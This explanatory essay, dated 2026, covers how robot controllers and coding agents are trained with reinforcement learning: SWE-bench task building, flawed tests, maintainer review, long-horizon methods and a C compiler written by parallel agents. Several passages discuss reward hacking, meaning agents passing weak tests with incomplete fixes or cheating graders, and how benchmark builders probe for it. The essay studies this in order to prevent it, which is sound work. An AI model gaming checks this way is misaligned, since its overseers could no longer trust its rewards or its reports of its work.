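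Simulation works much better for walking than for grasping. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. They trained a controller for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in about 20 minutes, and the second controller worked on a real robot. Walking suits simulation because the robot's body is rigid and its makers know its dimensions and weight. Most contact is between feet and ground, and a robot can usually recover from a small slip. The reward is also simple, because the simulator can compare the robot's speed with the speed the operator requested. A robot hand has to handle objects of unknown shape, weight and softness, and a small slip often ends the attempt.

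### Robot learning in 2026

To build leading robot controllers, developers now start with a model already trained on text, images and video, then train it to imitate people operating robots by remote control. This has replaced trial and error from scratch as the main way these controllers learn. The resulting vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It has some chance of succeeding at a new task before RL begins, much as a pre-trained coding model does.

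Demonstrations reduce the number of attempts, but they also take real time. An hour of remote control yields an hour of data, and Google DeepMind spent twelve months collecting thousands of hours for the first Gemini Robotics model. The effort must be repeated less often than in 2016, because much of what a model learns carries over. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version small enough to run on the robot itself can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data.

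RL on real robots has become much faster when it has a good starting point. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley taught robot arms precise tasks, such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard, with 1 to 2.5 hours of RL per task. People demonstrated each task first and took control when the arm went wrong. The arms reached near-perfect success, although each controller learned one task in one setting and needed a person nearby.

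Developers are also replacing hand-written simulators with world models, neural networks that learn from video and robot data to predict what the camera will show after a given action. In 2025, Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo to compare eight versions of a robot controller on five tasks. Veo's predictions of which versions would do better agreed well with the results of more than 1,600 real attempts. A world model can represent a bag or a cloth without equations for its physics, but it has to learn from real examples of how such objects behave, and developers still need real attempts to check its predictions.

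Scoring is also becoming easier. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches video to verify success and suggest corrections. It was 91.3% accurate at finding particular moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Such a model can score tasks that can't be judged from a pair of photographs, though it probably makes more mistakes than the bin test did.

Google DeepMind's latest model combines several of these methods. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates 30 to 100% higher than earlier models in tests on more than 200 tasks, with robots working 20 to 30% faster. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, turns real scenes into simulated training data and analyses failed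 attempts.

The same article describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of containers and placed them in the right compartments, with a success rate of 96%. This equals the 2018 result, but the task is harder because the robot uses five-fingered hands, has to put each part in a particular place, and works in a factory.

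The trial is a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long each took or the pace of the line. If the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets. If it does, and errors are independent, the robot would fill a set of ten correctly about two times in three.

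Results were weaker on tasks that need more dexterity. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports company figures from July 2026 for the earlier Gemini Robotics 2. A five-fingered robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in on 36%. It succeeded in 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, 40% with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. The newer model has probably improved on these rates, but even if its success rate with the dustpan doubled, the robot would still fail at that task about a third of the time.

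### How much of the problem is still feedback

Robots lag behind software agents only partly because of slow feedback. A hand with a poor sense of touch has difficulty lining up the threads of a light bulb, however much it practises. The supply of robots is also limited. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that Google makes the software but not the robots, and that many suitable bodies come from China, while the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese robots. Robotics also had no equivalent of the text and code used in pre-training. Slow feedback would therefore do less harm to a field that starts with plenty of data than the slow progress of robotics suggests.

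Feedback remains a serious limit when a robot has to be very reliable. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails once in 25 attempts on average, so developers soon collect examples of failures. At 99.9%, it fails once in 1,000 attempts on average. By the formula given earlier, each result then provides only about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 0.24 bits at 96%.

Proving reliability takes even longer than finding failures. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, developers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. One arm making a grasp every 35 seconds could do that in 29 hours. A task that takes five minutes would need 250 hours, and developers would have to restart the count after a major change to the controller. Simulation can reveal some failures earlier, but it is least trustworthy for slips, snags and soft materials, which cause many of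 the remaining failures.

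## Fixing a bug in a code repository

Fixing a bug in existing software is similar to picking an object out of a bin, in that an attempt is usually short and a program can score it. But with software, engineers can run thousands of attempts at once from the same starting point, which removes most of what made robot learning slow. The main weakness is the score, because the project's maintainers might reject a fix that passes every test.

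### One task from start to score

SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and many training tasks share its format. One of its tasks concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a number a when divided by p. A user reported that with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the function missed the answer x = 0, which is correct because 0⁵ = 0 and 289 = 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0.

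To turn the report into a task, engineers take the repository at the commit (saved version) just before SymPy's developers fixed the bug. They install it in a container, a sandbox with the right version of Python and the libraries the code needs. The agent receives the container and the text of the bug report, which programmers call an issue. It might search for the function, run the user's example, see that 0 is missing, add a check for that case and run the project's existing tests. The result is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

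The grader then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch. If they do, the patch hasn't broken anything else they cover. The agent doesn't see these tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass.

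Some developers also charge the agent for the computing it uses. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained a model with the reward

reward = success − λ × cost,

where success is 0 or 1, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company used a different λ for each level of effort that a user can choose, so that one training run taught the model to work both quickly and thoroughly.

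### Making tasks in bulk

Open-source projects have recorded millions of repairs, and software can convert some of them into tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-rebench* from about 450,000 pull requests in more than 30,000 repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which its maintainers can merge into the main code or reject. The researchers kept merged changes that resolved a single issue, touched no more than 15 files and added or altered tests, which left about 153,400 candidates.

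Installing old software was harder than finding it. A language model read each project's documentation, wrote installation instructions and revised them when they produced errors. Its instructions worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. The researchers then ran the tests before and after the human repair, and kept a task if at least one test failed before the repair and every test passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests, from 3,468 repositories.

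Later collections are larger and more varied. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) has more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) draws on 5,200 repositories. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. They also believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which can supply tasks no competitor has.

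Engineers can also start with working software and break it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) installed 128 Python projects for *SWE-smith* and introduced bugs in five ways. They kept only the bugs that made at least one existing test fail.

| Method | How it makes a bug | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model edit | A model puts a mistake into a function | 56.0% | 0.38 cents |
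| Model rewrite | A model writes a function again from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents |
| Reversed repair | A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53 cents |
| Rule-based edit | A program deletes a loop, changes an operator or the like | 40.2% | almost nothing |
| Combination | A program joins several bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | almost nothing |

This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents each, and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The price includes written bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Reports for the rest would add roughly $1,000, at about 2.5 cents each. Tasks from the same project shared a container, so the whole collection took up 295 gigabytes. The researchers estimated that a separate container for every task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

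Artificial bugs seem to be nearly as useful for training as real ones. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model to imitate 507 successful repairs from each source of bugs, then tested them on real bugs. The copy trained on bugs made by reversing real repairs solved 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for model rewrites and 8.6% for rule-based edits. The margins of error are nearly two percentage points, so these three results are indistinguishable. The copy trained on model edits did clearly worse, at 5.7%. Because the copies imitated a stronger model rather than learning through RL, the experiment shows that models can learn from these tasks, but not how well the tasks' tests work as a reward. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make artificial bugs more realistic by training a model on reversed real repairs, so that it learns to turn correct code into the kind of faulty code programmers have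 written.

### Compared with a robot arm

| Property | Grasping with a real arm | Repairing code in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Objects land in a new arrangement each time | The same files return in seconds |
| Copies | 6 to 14 arms in Google's projects | More than 10,000 containers at once at some companies |
| Wear | Grippers wear down and arms break | None that affects the task |
| Danger | Collisions can damage the arm | A bad command ruins a disposable copy |
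| Score | Two photographs, rarely wrong | A test suite, wrong fairly often |

The figure of 10,000 containers comes from Kourabi and Patel, who mention the developer of the Kimi models as an example. If each attempt took ten minutes, 10,000 containers would get through 580,000 attempts in less than ten hours. Seven robot arms took four months to make that many grasps. At 100,000 tokens an attempt and $15 per million tokens, the text would cost about $870,000. A developer with enough money could therefore finish the practice overnight, whereas Google would have needed hundreds of arms to do the same.

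Exact resets take some care. A test that depends on the date, an outside server or a library that has since changed may fail whatever the agent does. For this reason, Badertdinov and colleagues recorded the exact version of every library, and *SWE-rebench V2* flags tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. Engineers need to solve these problems only once per task, while somebody has to reset a robot's puzzle after every grasp. A container's safety also depends on keeping the agent away from real systems outside it.

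The sim-to-real gap is small because a container runs the actual program with the same tools that a developer would use. A robot simulator, by contrast, has to approximate friction, contact and the stretch of a toy octopus's tentacle. A patch that corrects `nthroot_mod` in the container will also correct it on a user's computer, barring differences between the two machines.

The container mainly leaves out the people and systems around the code. A developer can ask a colleague what a vague report means, and some bugs appear only when thousands of customers use a program at once. Companies are adding some of these missing parts. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving towards a full workplace with GitHub, a code editor and Linear, a program for tracking tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe environments in which the agent receives a request on Slack for a change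 when it is halfway through. Heavy traffic is harder to reproduce, although engineers can generate artificial load. For an ordinary bug, these omissions have little effect on how the code behaves but more on what counts as a good repair, since colleagues and customers have to live with it.

### What attempts and tasks cost

Erdil and colleagues estimated that a group of 64 attempts would cost $480, or $2,400 over five training runs. They assumed that each attempt would use 500,000 tokens, much more than was usual when they wrote. In August 2025, attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks used about 20,000 tokens, and in their own experience, attempts at newer training tasks used about 100,000. They reached 500,000 by assuming another year of fivefold growth. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 for a group and $480 over five runs.

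Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells such tasks, and they used the estimate to argue that AI companies should pay a few thousand dollars for each one. A poor task wastes the computing used on it, so it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task and then spend $2,400 on computing for it. This is a good reason to avoid bad tasks, but it doesn't show that developers should spend as much on a task as on computing, because a $500 task might be almost as good as a $2,000 one.

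Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a lower range of $10 to $1,000 for the computing. He assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's estimate works out at 320 attempts, which is within his range, so they disagree almost entirely about the price of an attempt. Retail prices include a profit margin, which supports his lower price. So does the fact that many training tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens, though the hardest can need more.

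A reader replied that Greenblatt's range was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a developer might make 100 updates with about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts in all. That seems to be the total for a whole training run, which normally covers many tasks, so the figure would apply to a single task only if the model trained on little else.

Well-made tasks are expensive to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, rarely, $20,000 for especially complex software. A developer pays four or five times as much for exclusive access. Even a $200 task costs several thousand times as much as a SWE-smith task. Much of the extra work goes into the grader, which builders revise repeatedly as they discover ways to cheat it. But a developer pays for the grader only once. Spread over 320 attempts, a $2,000 task costs $6.25 an attempt, slightly less than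 the $7.50 of text in Mechanize's estimate.

### When the tests are wrong

An agent that solved the SymPy task exactly as described could still receive a reward of 0. SymPy's developers had fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod` in one pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one. OpenAI found that its models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

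This was one of many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that engineers had already checked by hand. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The share for the whole set is lower, because the audited problems were the most likely to be faulty, but these alone make up about 16% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the error rate was between 5 and 10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

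The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require a particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct fix that gives the function a different name fails before the tests begin.

Such a task does more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose 64 attempts include 30 valid repairs, but only one uses the name `get_annotation`. By the GRPO formula given earlier, that attempt has an advantage of about +7.9 and the other 63 have −0.13. The update strongly favours that attempt and slightly discourages the other 29 valid repairs.

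A model may also have learned the name from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development, and it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

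OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its models and engineers examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the main problem the engineers reported was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Both benchmarks take their tests from old pull requests. Programmers write such tests to check their own changes and have no reason to make them fair to someone who solves the problem differently.

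Tests that check too little invite reward hacking. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them before a model does. The author of a task plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then writes a correct solution that looks quite unlike the official one, to see whether the grader rejects it. Devin, a coding agent, also searches for ways to cheat.

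Automatic checking used to be a poor substitute for this work. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests were fair and whether its description was clear. It was right about the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer, and right about the descriptions 79% of the time, compared with 80%. Newer agents do much better. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents ran the tests, inspected the code and flagged 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers flagged 249. Producing tasks with sound tests in bulk should therefore become cheaper, although the engineers still noticed incomplete tests more than twice as often as the agents did.

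### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Even a sound test suite checks only whether the program behaves correctly, but people also have to read, extend and repair the code later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote code that functioned but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

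In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would merge 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled its results so that 68% counted as a full score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

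Some of the rejected patches had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem. An agent trained on those tests would have received full reward for those patches.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was old by late 2026, so current models probably do better. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

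The 68% figure implies that if one maintainer's decision were the reward, about a third of the work a project had once accepted would count as failure. Maintainers are also slower and more expensive than a test suite, and they could not read the 580,000 attempts that containers could produce overnight.

Reviewers also miss some faults. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later repair were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes needed one, the figure for agents would be about 15%. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change, so carelessness may not explain the whole difference. The timing matters more for training, because a fault found after the merge comes too late to affect the reward unless the developer keeps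 the attempts and waits.

Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to let software apply a maintainer's judgment repeatedly. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each, which would cost at least $4,000 a task at an assumed $100 an hour. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and less important points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0.

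The grader still checks several of these criteria automatically. It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. It also checks that the patch doesn't change unrelated files. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, a model edits the hidden tests to use the names the agent chose, and the tests then run as usual. A model also reviews the patch's style and design.

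A C++ project needed a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. Ordinary tests miss this because the result on the screen is identical. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each warning would be saved. The maintainer required a fix before the code could be merged.

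Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter version, released in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both without being told. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These are averages of weighted scores, so they don't measure the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

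The merged human fixes weren't a reliable standard either. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project accepted, often because closer inspection found cases the original had missed. In one project, an agent checking the task found a security hole in the accepted code.

Cognition's training of SWE-2 gives some idea of whether RL can improve this kind of work. It built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which had already gone through extensive RL on coding. Cognition tripled its number of environments and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make the graders harder to fool. The score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, and from K3's 17.7% to 23.9% on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition also changed its training algorithm, so the gains can't be attributed to better graders alone. It wrote both the benchmark and the training tasks, so both may favour the same habits. SWE-2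 was within five points of Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1 but almost 22 points behind on 2.0, where the tasks are larger and the maintainers' demands are stricter.

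## Building software over hours and days

Projects that take hours or days are harder to learn from than bug fixes that take minutes. An agent may spend three hours installing libraries and writing correct code, then make one bad change that causes the final tests to fail. If all eight attempts in a group fail after twelve hours each, GRPO gets no training signal from 96 hours of work.

Some mistakes also stay hidden until the project grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code for patterns. The first request covers only Python files, and later ones add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass the first set of tests but will have to rewrite much of its code when the next request arrives. The first tests can't distinguish this design from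 one that keeps each language in its own replaceable component.

Researchers have tried several ways of cutting long projects into pieces that are cheaper to learn from.

### Training on part of a twelve-hour task

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce machine learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. The researchers considered RL on complete attempts infeasible at that length.

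The researchers first trained the model to imitate a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by predicting the text of thousands of its attempts. These attempts were too long for the model to process at once, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, then skips to one stretch of the later work. After this training, the model took an average of 733 turns per task instead of 115, and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 1.5. Its score on PaperBench, a test based on 20 papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

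The researchers then used RL, stopping every attempt after two hours and having another model grade the unfinished code against a list of criteria. Later stages raised the limit to four hours and then six. The PaperBench score rose from 57.3 after the first stage to 58.7 after the second and 62.6 after the third.

Imitation therefore added 17.3 points and RL only 6.7. A developer that already has the best model has no stronger one to imitate, so it would depend more on RL. The score kept rising as the time limit increased to six hours, but the model had also received more training by then. Gains on other kinds of work were small. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, RL raised the number of tasks solved from 304 to 314 out of 500.

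The fixed limit also caused a delay, because all the attempts ended at once and the machines running the agents sat idle while the attempts queued for grading. The researchers used that time to start the next round of attempts, and carried unfinished ones over.

A time limit also works only if unfinished work can earn a meaningful score. A half-finished database migration may be worthless, even though a half-finished reproduction may satisfy half the criteria. The limit also favours choices that bring benefits before it expires. If attempts end after two hours, training gives an agent no reason to spend an hour on a design that would save three hours later.

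### Restarting from the middle

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the task at full length but stopped repeating the parts that had gone well. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk. After every turn, the system saves the agent's conversation so far and the changes to the disk. Saving only the changes keeps these snapshots small. The researchers also banned programs that keep running in the background, so they didn't have to save the machine's memory.

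Suppose an attempt fails after 100 turns. The same model reads a record of the attempt and the test results, picks a point from which the work could still succeed, such as the end of turn 60, and writes a new turn 61. The system restores the snapshot from that point, so the first 60 turns don't have to run again. It then carries out the new turn and lets the agent continue without further help.

In training, each task gets eight attempts, two from the beginning and three that branch from each of those. If both original attempts fail, a successful branch receives an advantage of 1 and a failed branch receives 0, so one success is enough to learn from. The researchers remove the diagnosis of the failure from the text used for the update, so the model learns to make the correction in ordinary conditions, when it can't see the final test results.

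They trained a model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B, and compared it with standard GRPO on the same tasks.

| Measure | Before RL | Standard GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | – | 3.77 hours | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT scored 13.9 points higher than GRPO on average, and each of its training steps took 39.5% less time. But GRPO left the model worse than before on two of the three tests, which suggests that the run went badly and a better one might have narrowed the gap. SPROUT's average gain of 13.2 points over the original model doesn't depend on that comparison.

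Snapshots are much less useful without detailed test results. In an experiment without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks at the first attempt, and 85.8% once SPROUT had restarted its failures. When the model was told that an attempt had failed but not which tests it had failed, it solved 53.1%. These rates don't measure what the model can do unaided, because it had information about the final tests.

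Restarts also solve more tasks in sequence than in parallel. In a further experiment on DeepSWE, the first attempts solved 46.0% of tasks. Eight restarts planned together raised this to 76.1%. Up to eight restarts run one after another, each planned after the previous one had failed, raised it to 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens. The sequence takes longer, though, because each restart has to wait for the one before it, while restarts planned together can run at the same time.

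### Credit for progress along the way

Cursor, which trains coding models for its own code editor, said when it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 that credit assignment was getting harder as attempts reached hundreds of thousands of tokens. One remedy is to run the tests throughout an attempt. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, gave each agent a second sandbox, which repeats every change to the code and runs the tests while the agent carries on in the first. For bug repairs, the system measures progress as

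progress = share of failing tests now fixed − 0.1 if any working test has broken − 0.5 × share of working tests broken.

Suppose a bug causes four tests to fail while 100 others pass. An edit that fixes two of the four raises progress from 0 to 0.5. If the next edit breaks one of the 100, progress falls by 0.105. Repairing the damage restores the 0.105, so the agent can't gain by breaking code and then fixing it.

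The training system multiplies each change in progress by 0.2 and adds the result to the step's ordinary advantage. This raises the first edit's advantage by 0.1 and lowers the second's by about 0.02. Steps before an edit also get some of its credit, because the agent has to find the right function before correcting it. The step just before the edit gets 18%, and the step ten places before the edit gets 7%. The agent also gets a little credit for finding and opening the relevant files.

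Training with SWE-MILE raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 63.8%, compared with 58.2% for GRPO. Without the credit for progress, the model scored 59.4%. SWE-MILE also improved the model's score on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests writing whole programs from a description, from 25.7 to 33.1, compared with 28.0 for GRPO.

The extra testing delayed an attempt by only about two seconds on average. The agents changed the code about four times per attempt, and each test run took about seven seconds. These attempts took many steps but little time, averaging less than six minutes of text generation. If a test suite took an hour, the second sandbox could fall far behind the agent.

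Frequent scoring can also discourage redesign. For whole programs, the system scores each step by the change in the number of passing tests, up to a gain of three or a loss of six. An agent that breaks six tests in one step and repairs all six in another therefore loses six points and regains only three. Replacing a poor design often breaks many tests at once, so this rule penalises some rewrites that would improve the program.

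### Rewarding only the result

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a pass/fail score at the end of a task can be enough feedback for training. They think it has looked inadequate because developers give the model too few attempts at hard tasks, so many groups of attempts contain no success, and because they let the model's behaviour narrow as it trains. When a model practises repeatedly on a small set of tasks, its attempts become more alike, so it is less likely to discover anything new.

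They therefore used groups of 32, penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and used each batch of attempts for a single update. The main benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday applications. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed every test. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model completed 83.2% of the standard test tasks, up from 32.4%.

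The researchers then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time. Using groups of eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, and using each batch for two updates lowered it by 17.4 points. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed lowered it by 1.8 points, so the pass/fail reward did at least as well. A similar approach, with groups of 16, raised a smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%.

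This is good evidence that some failures of outcome-only training come from the way developers run it. It may explain why GRPO did so badly in the SPROUT comparison. It is weaker evidence against SWE-MILE, because Pu and colleagues gave partial credit as one score for a whole attempt, while SWE-MILE credits each step separately. They also trained only once with each setting, and a difference of 1.8 points could be due to chance.

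The machine time required is a more serious concern. Agents had at most 50 turns per attempt in the AppWorld training and 80 in the bug-fixing training, whereas KLong averaged 733 after imitation training. Each of the 90 AppWorld updates used 2,880 attempts, so if each attempt took twelve hours, a single update would need 34,560 hours of machine time.

Developers may not have to train models on full-length tasks, though. The AppWorld model was trained with a limit of 50 turns and improved when the test allowed 100. On the harder test set, which includes applications it had never used, its score rose from 54.6% to 66.1%.

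*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one attempt at a time to avoid waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. It compared each attempt with earlier results on the same task. Success rates rose during training, but the paper used small models and measured success only on the training tasks.

### A C compiler written in two weeks

All these methods need a way to tell whether the work is going well. A project from February 2026 shows how much agents can do with good checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They had no internet access and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can compile the database SQLite, the game Doom, and the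 Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the project in a container, and no agent directed the others. To claim a job, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same job had to choose a different one. When the agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and removed the file. A new session then started in a fresh container, where the only record of earlier sessions was the code and notes in the project.

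Existing test suites for C compilers had hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. The agents tended to waste hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered the whole suite. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to compile it.

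This division of labour failed with the Linux kernel. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a new test that used GCC, an established compiler he could trust. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the test moved some of those files back to GCC and ran again.

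If one of 1,024 files were faulty, ten tests would be enough to find it, because each test would halve the number of files that could be at fault. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some files worked individually but failed in pairs, so Carlini needed another search to find those pairs.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents produced 140 million tokens. At 60 tokens a second, each agent would have spent about 40 hours writing, or 12% of the two weeks. Carlini doesn't say whether the agents ran continuously, but tests and compilation probably took up much of the remaining time.

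Treating the whole project as a single RL episode would be impractical, because a group of 64 attempts would cost about $1.3 million and take two weeks to produce one update. But a developer could turn each failing test into a separate task that starts from the code as it was when the test failed. The checks that guided the agents would then supply thousands of quick rewards.

The compiler's weaknesses were mostly in areas that the tests covered poorly or that required large changes. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The compiler's own Rust code was reasonable, but far below what an expert would write. To start Linux on some processors, a compiler has to produce a component of at most 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced one of more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that component.

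Progress also became harder towards the end, when new features and repairs often broke existing features. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but several problems remained despite his efforts. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones would probably get further.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler toolkit, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) takes from the review the point that AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

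### Projects without a trusted reference

A C compiler is an unusually good project for agents because other people have already defined what it should do and written the tests. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, has the same advantage. Epoch AI explains that the rebuilt program must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent hasn't seen. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

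Memorisation may have inflated these scores, but it doesn't explain all the successes. Epoch AI reports that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of it.

Somebody has to decide how a new product should behave and write tests for it. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, even though he could start from existing test suites. A developer who wants thousands of varied projects for training would have to have people repeat this work many times, or trust models to do it.

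*SlopCodeBench* gives some idea of how agents perform with only a description. It contains 36 projects, each with three to eight stages. The agent sees the requirements and some examples but never the tests. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, passed the core tests in 66.8% of stages, but passed every test, including those from earlier stages, in only 14.8%. No model completed a whole project without a mistake.

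The agents had usually built something that did the main job but mishandled errors and unusual cases. Some of these failures would probably disappear if the agents could run the tests and try again, as Carlini's agents did. Newer models would also do better. Even so, a model that has to infer the unusual cases from a description can't be sure when it has finished.

### When working parts make a working whole

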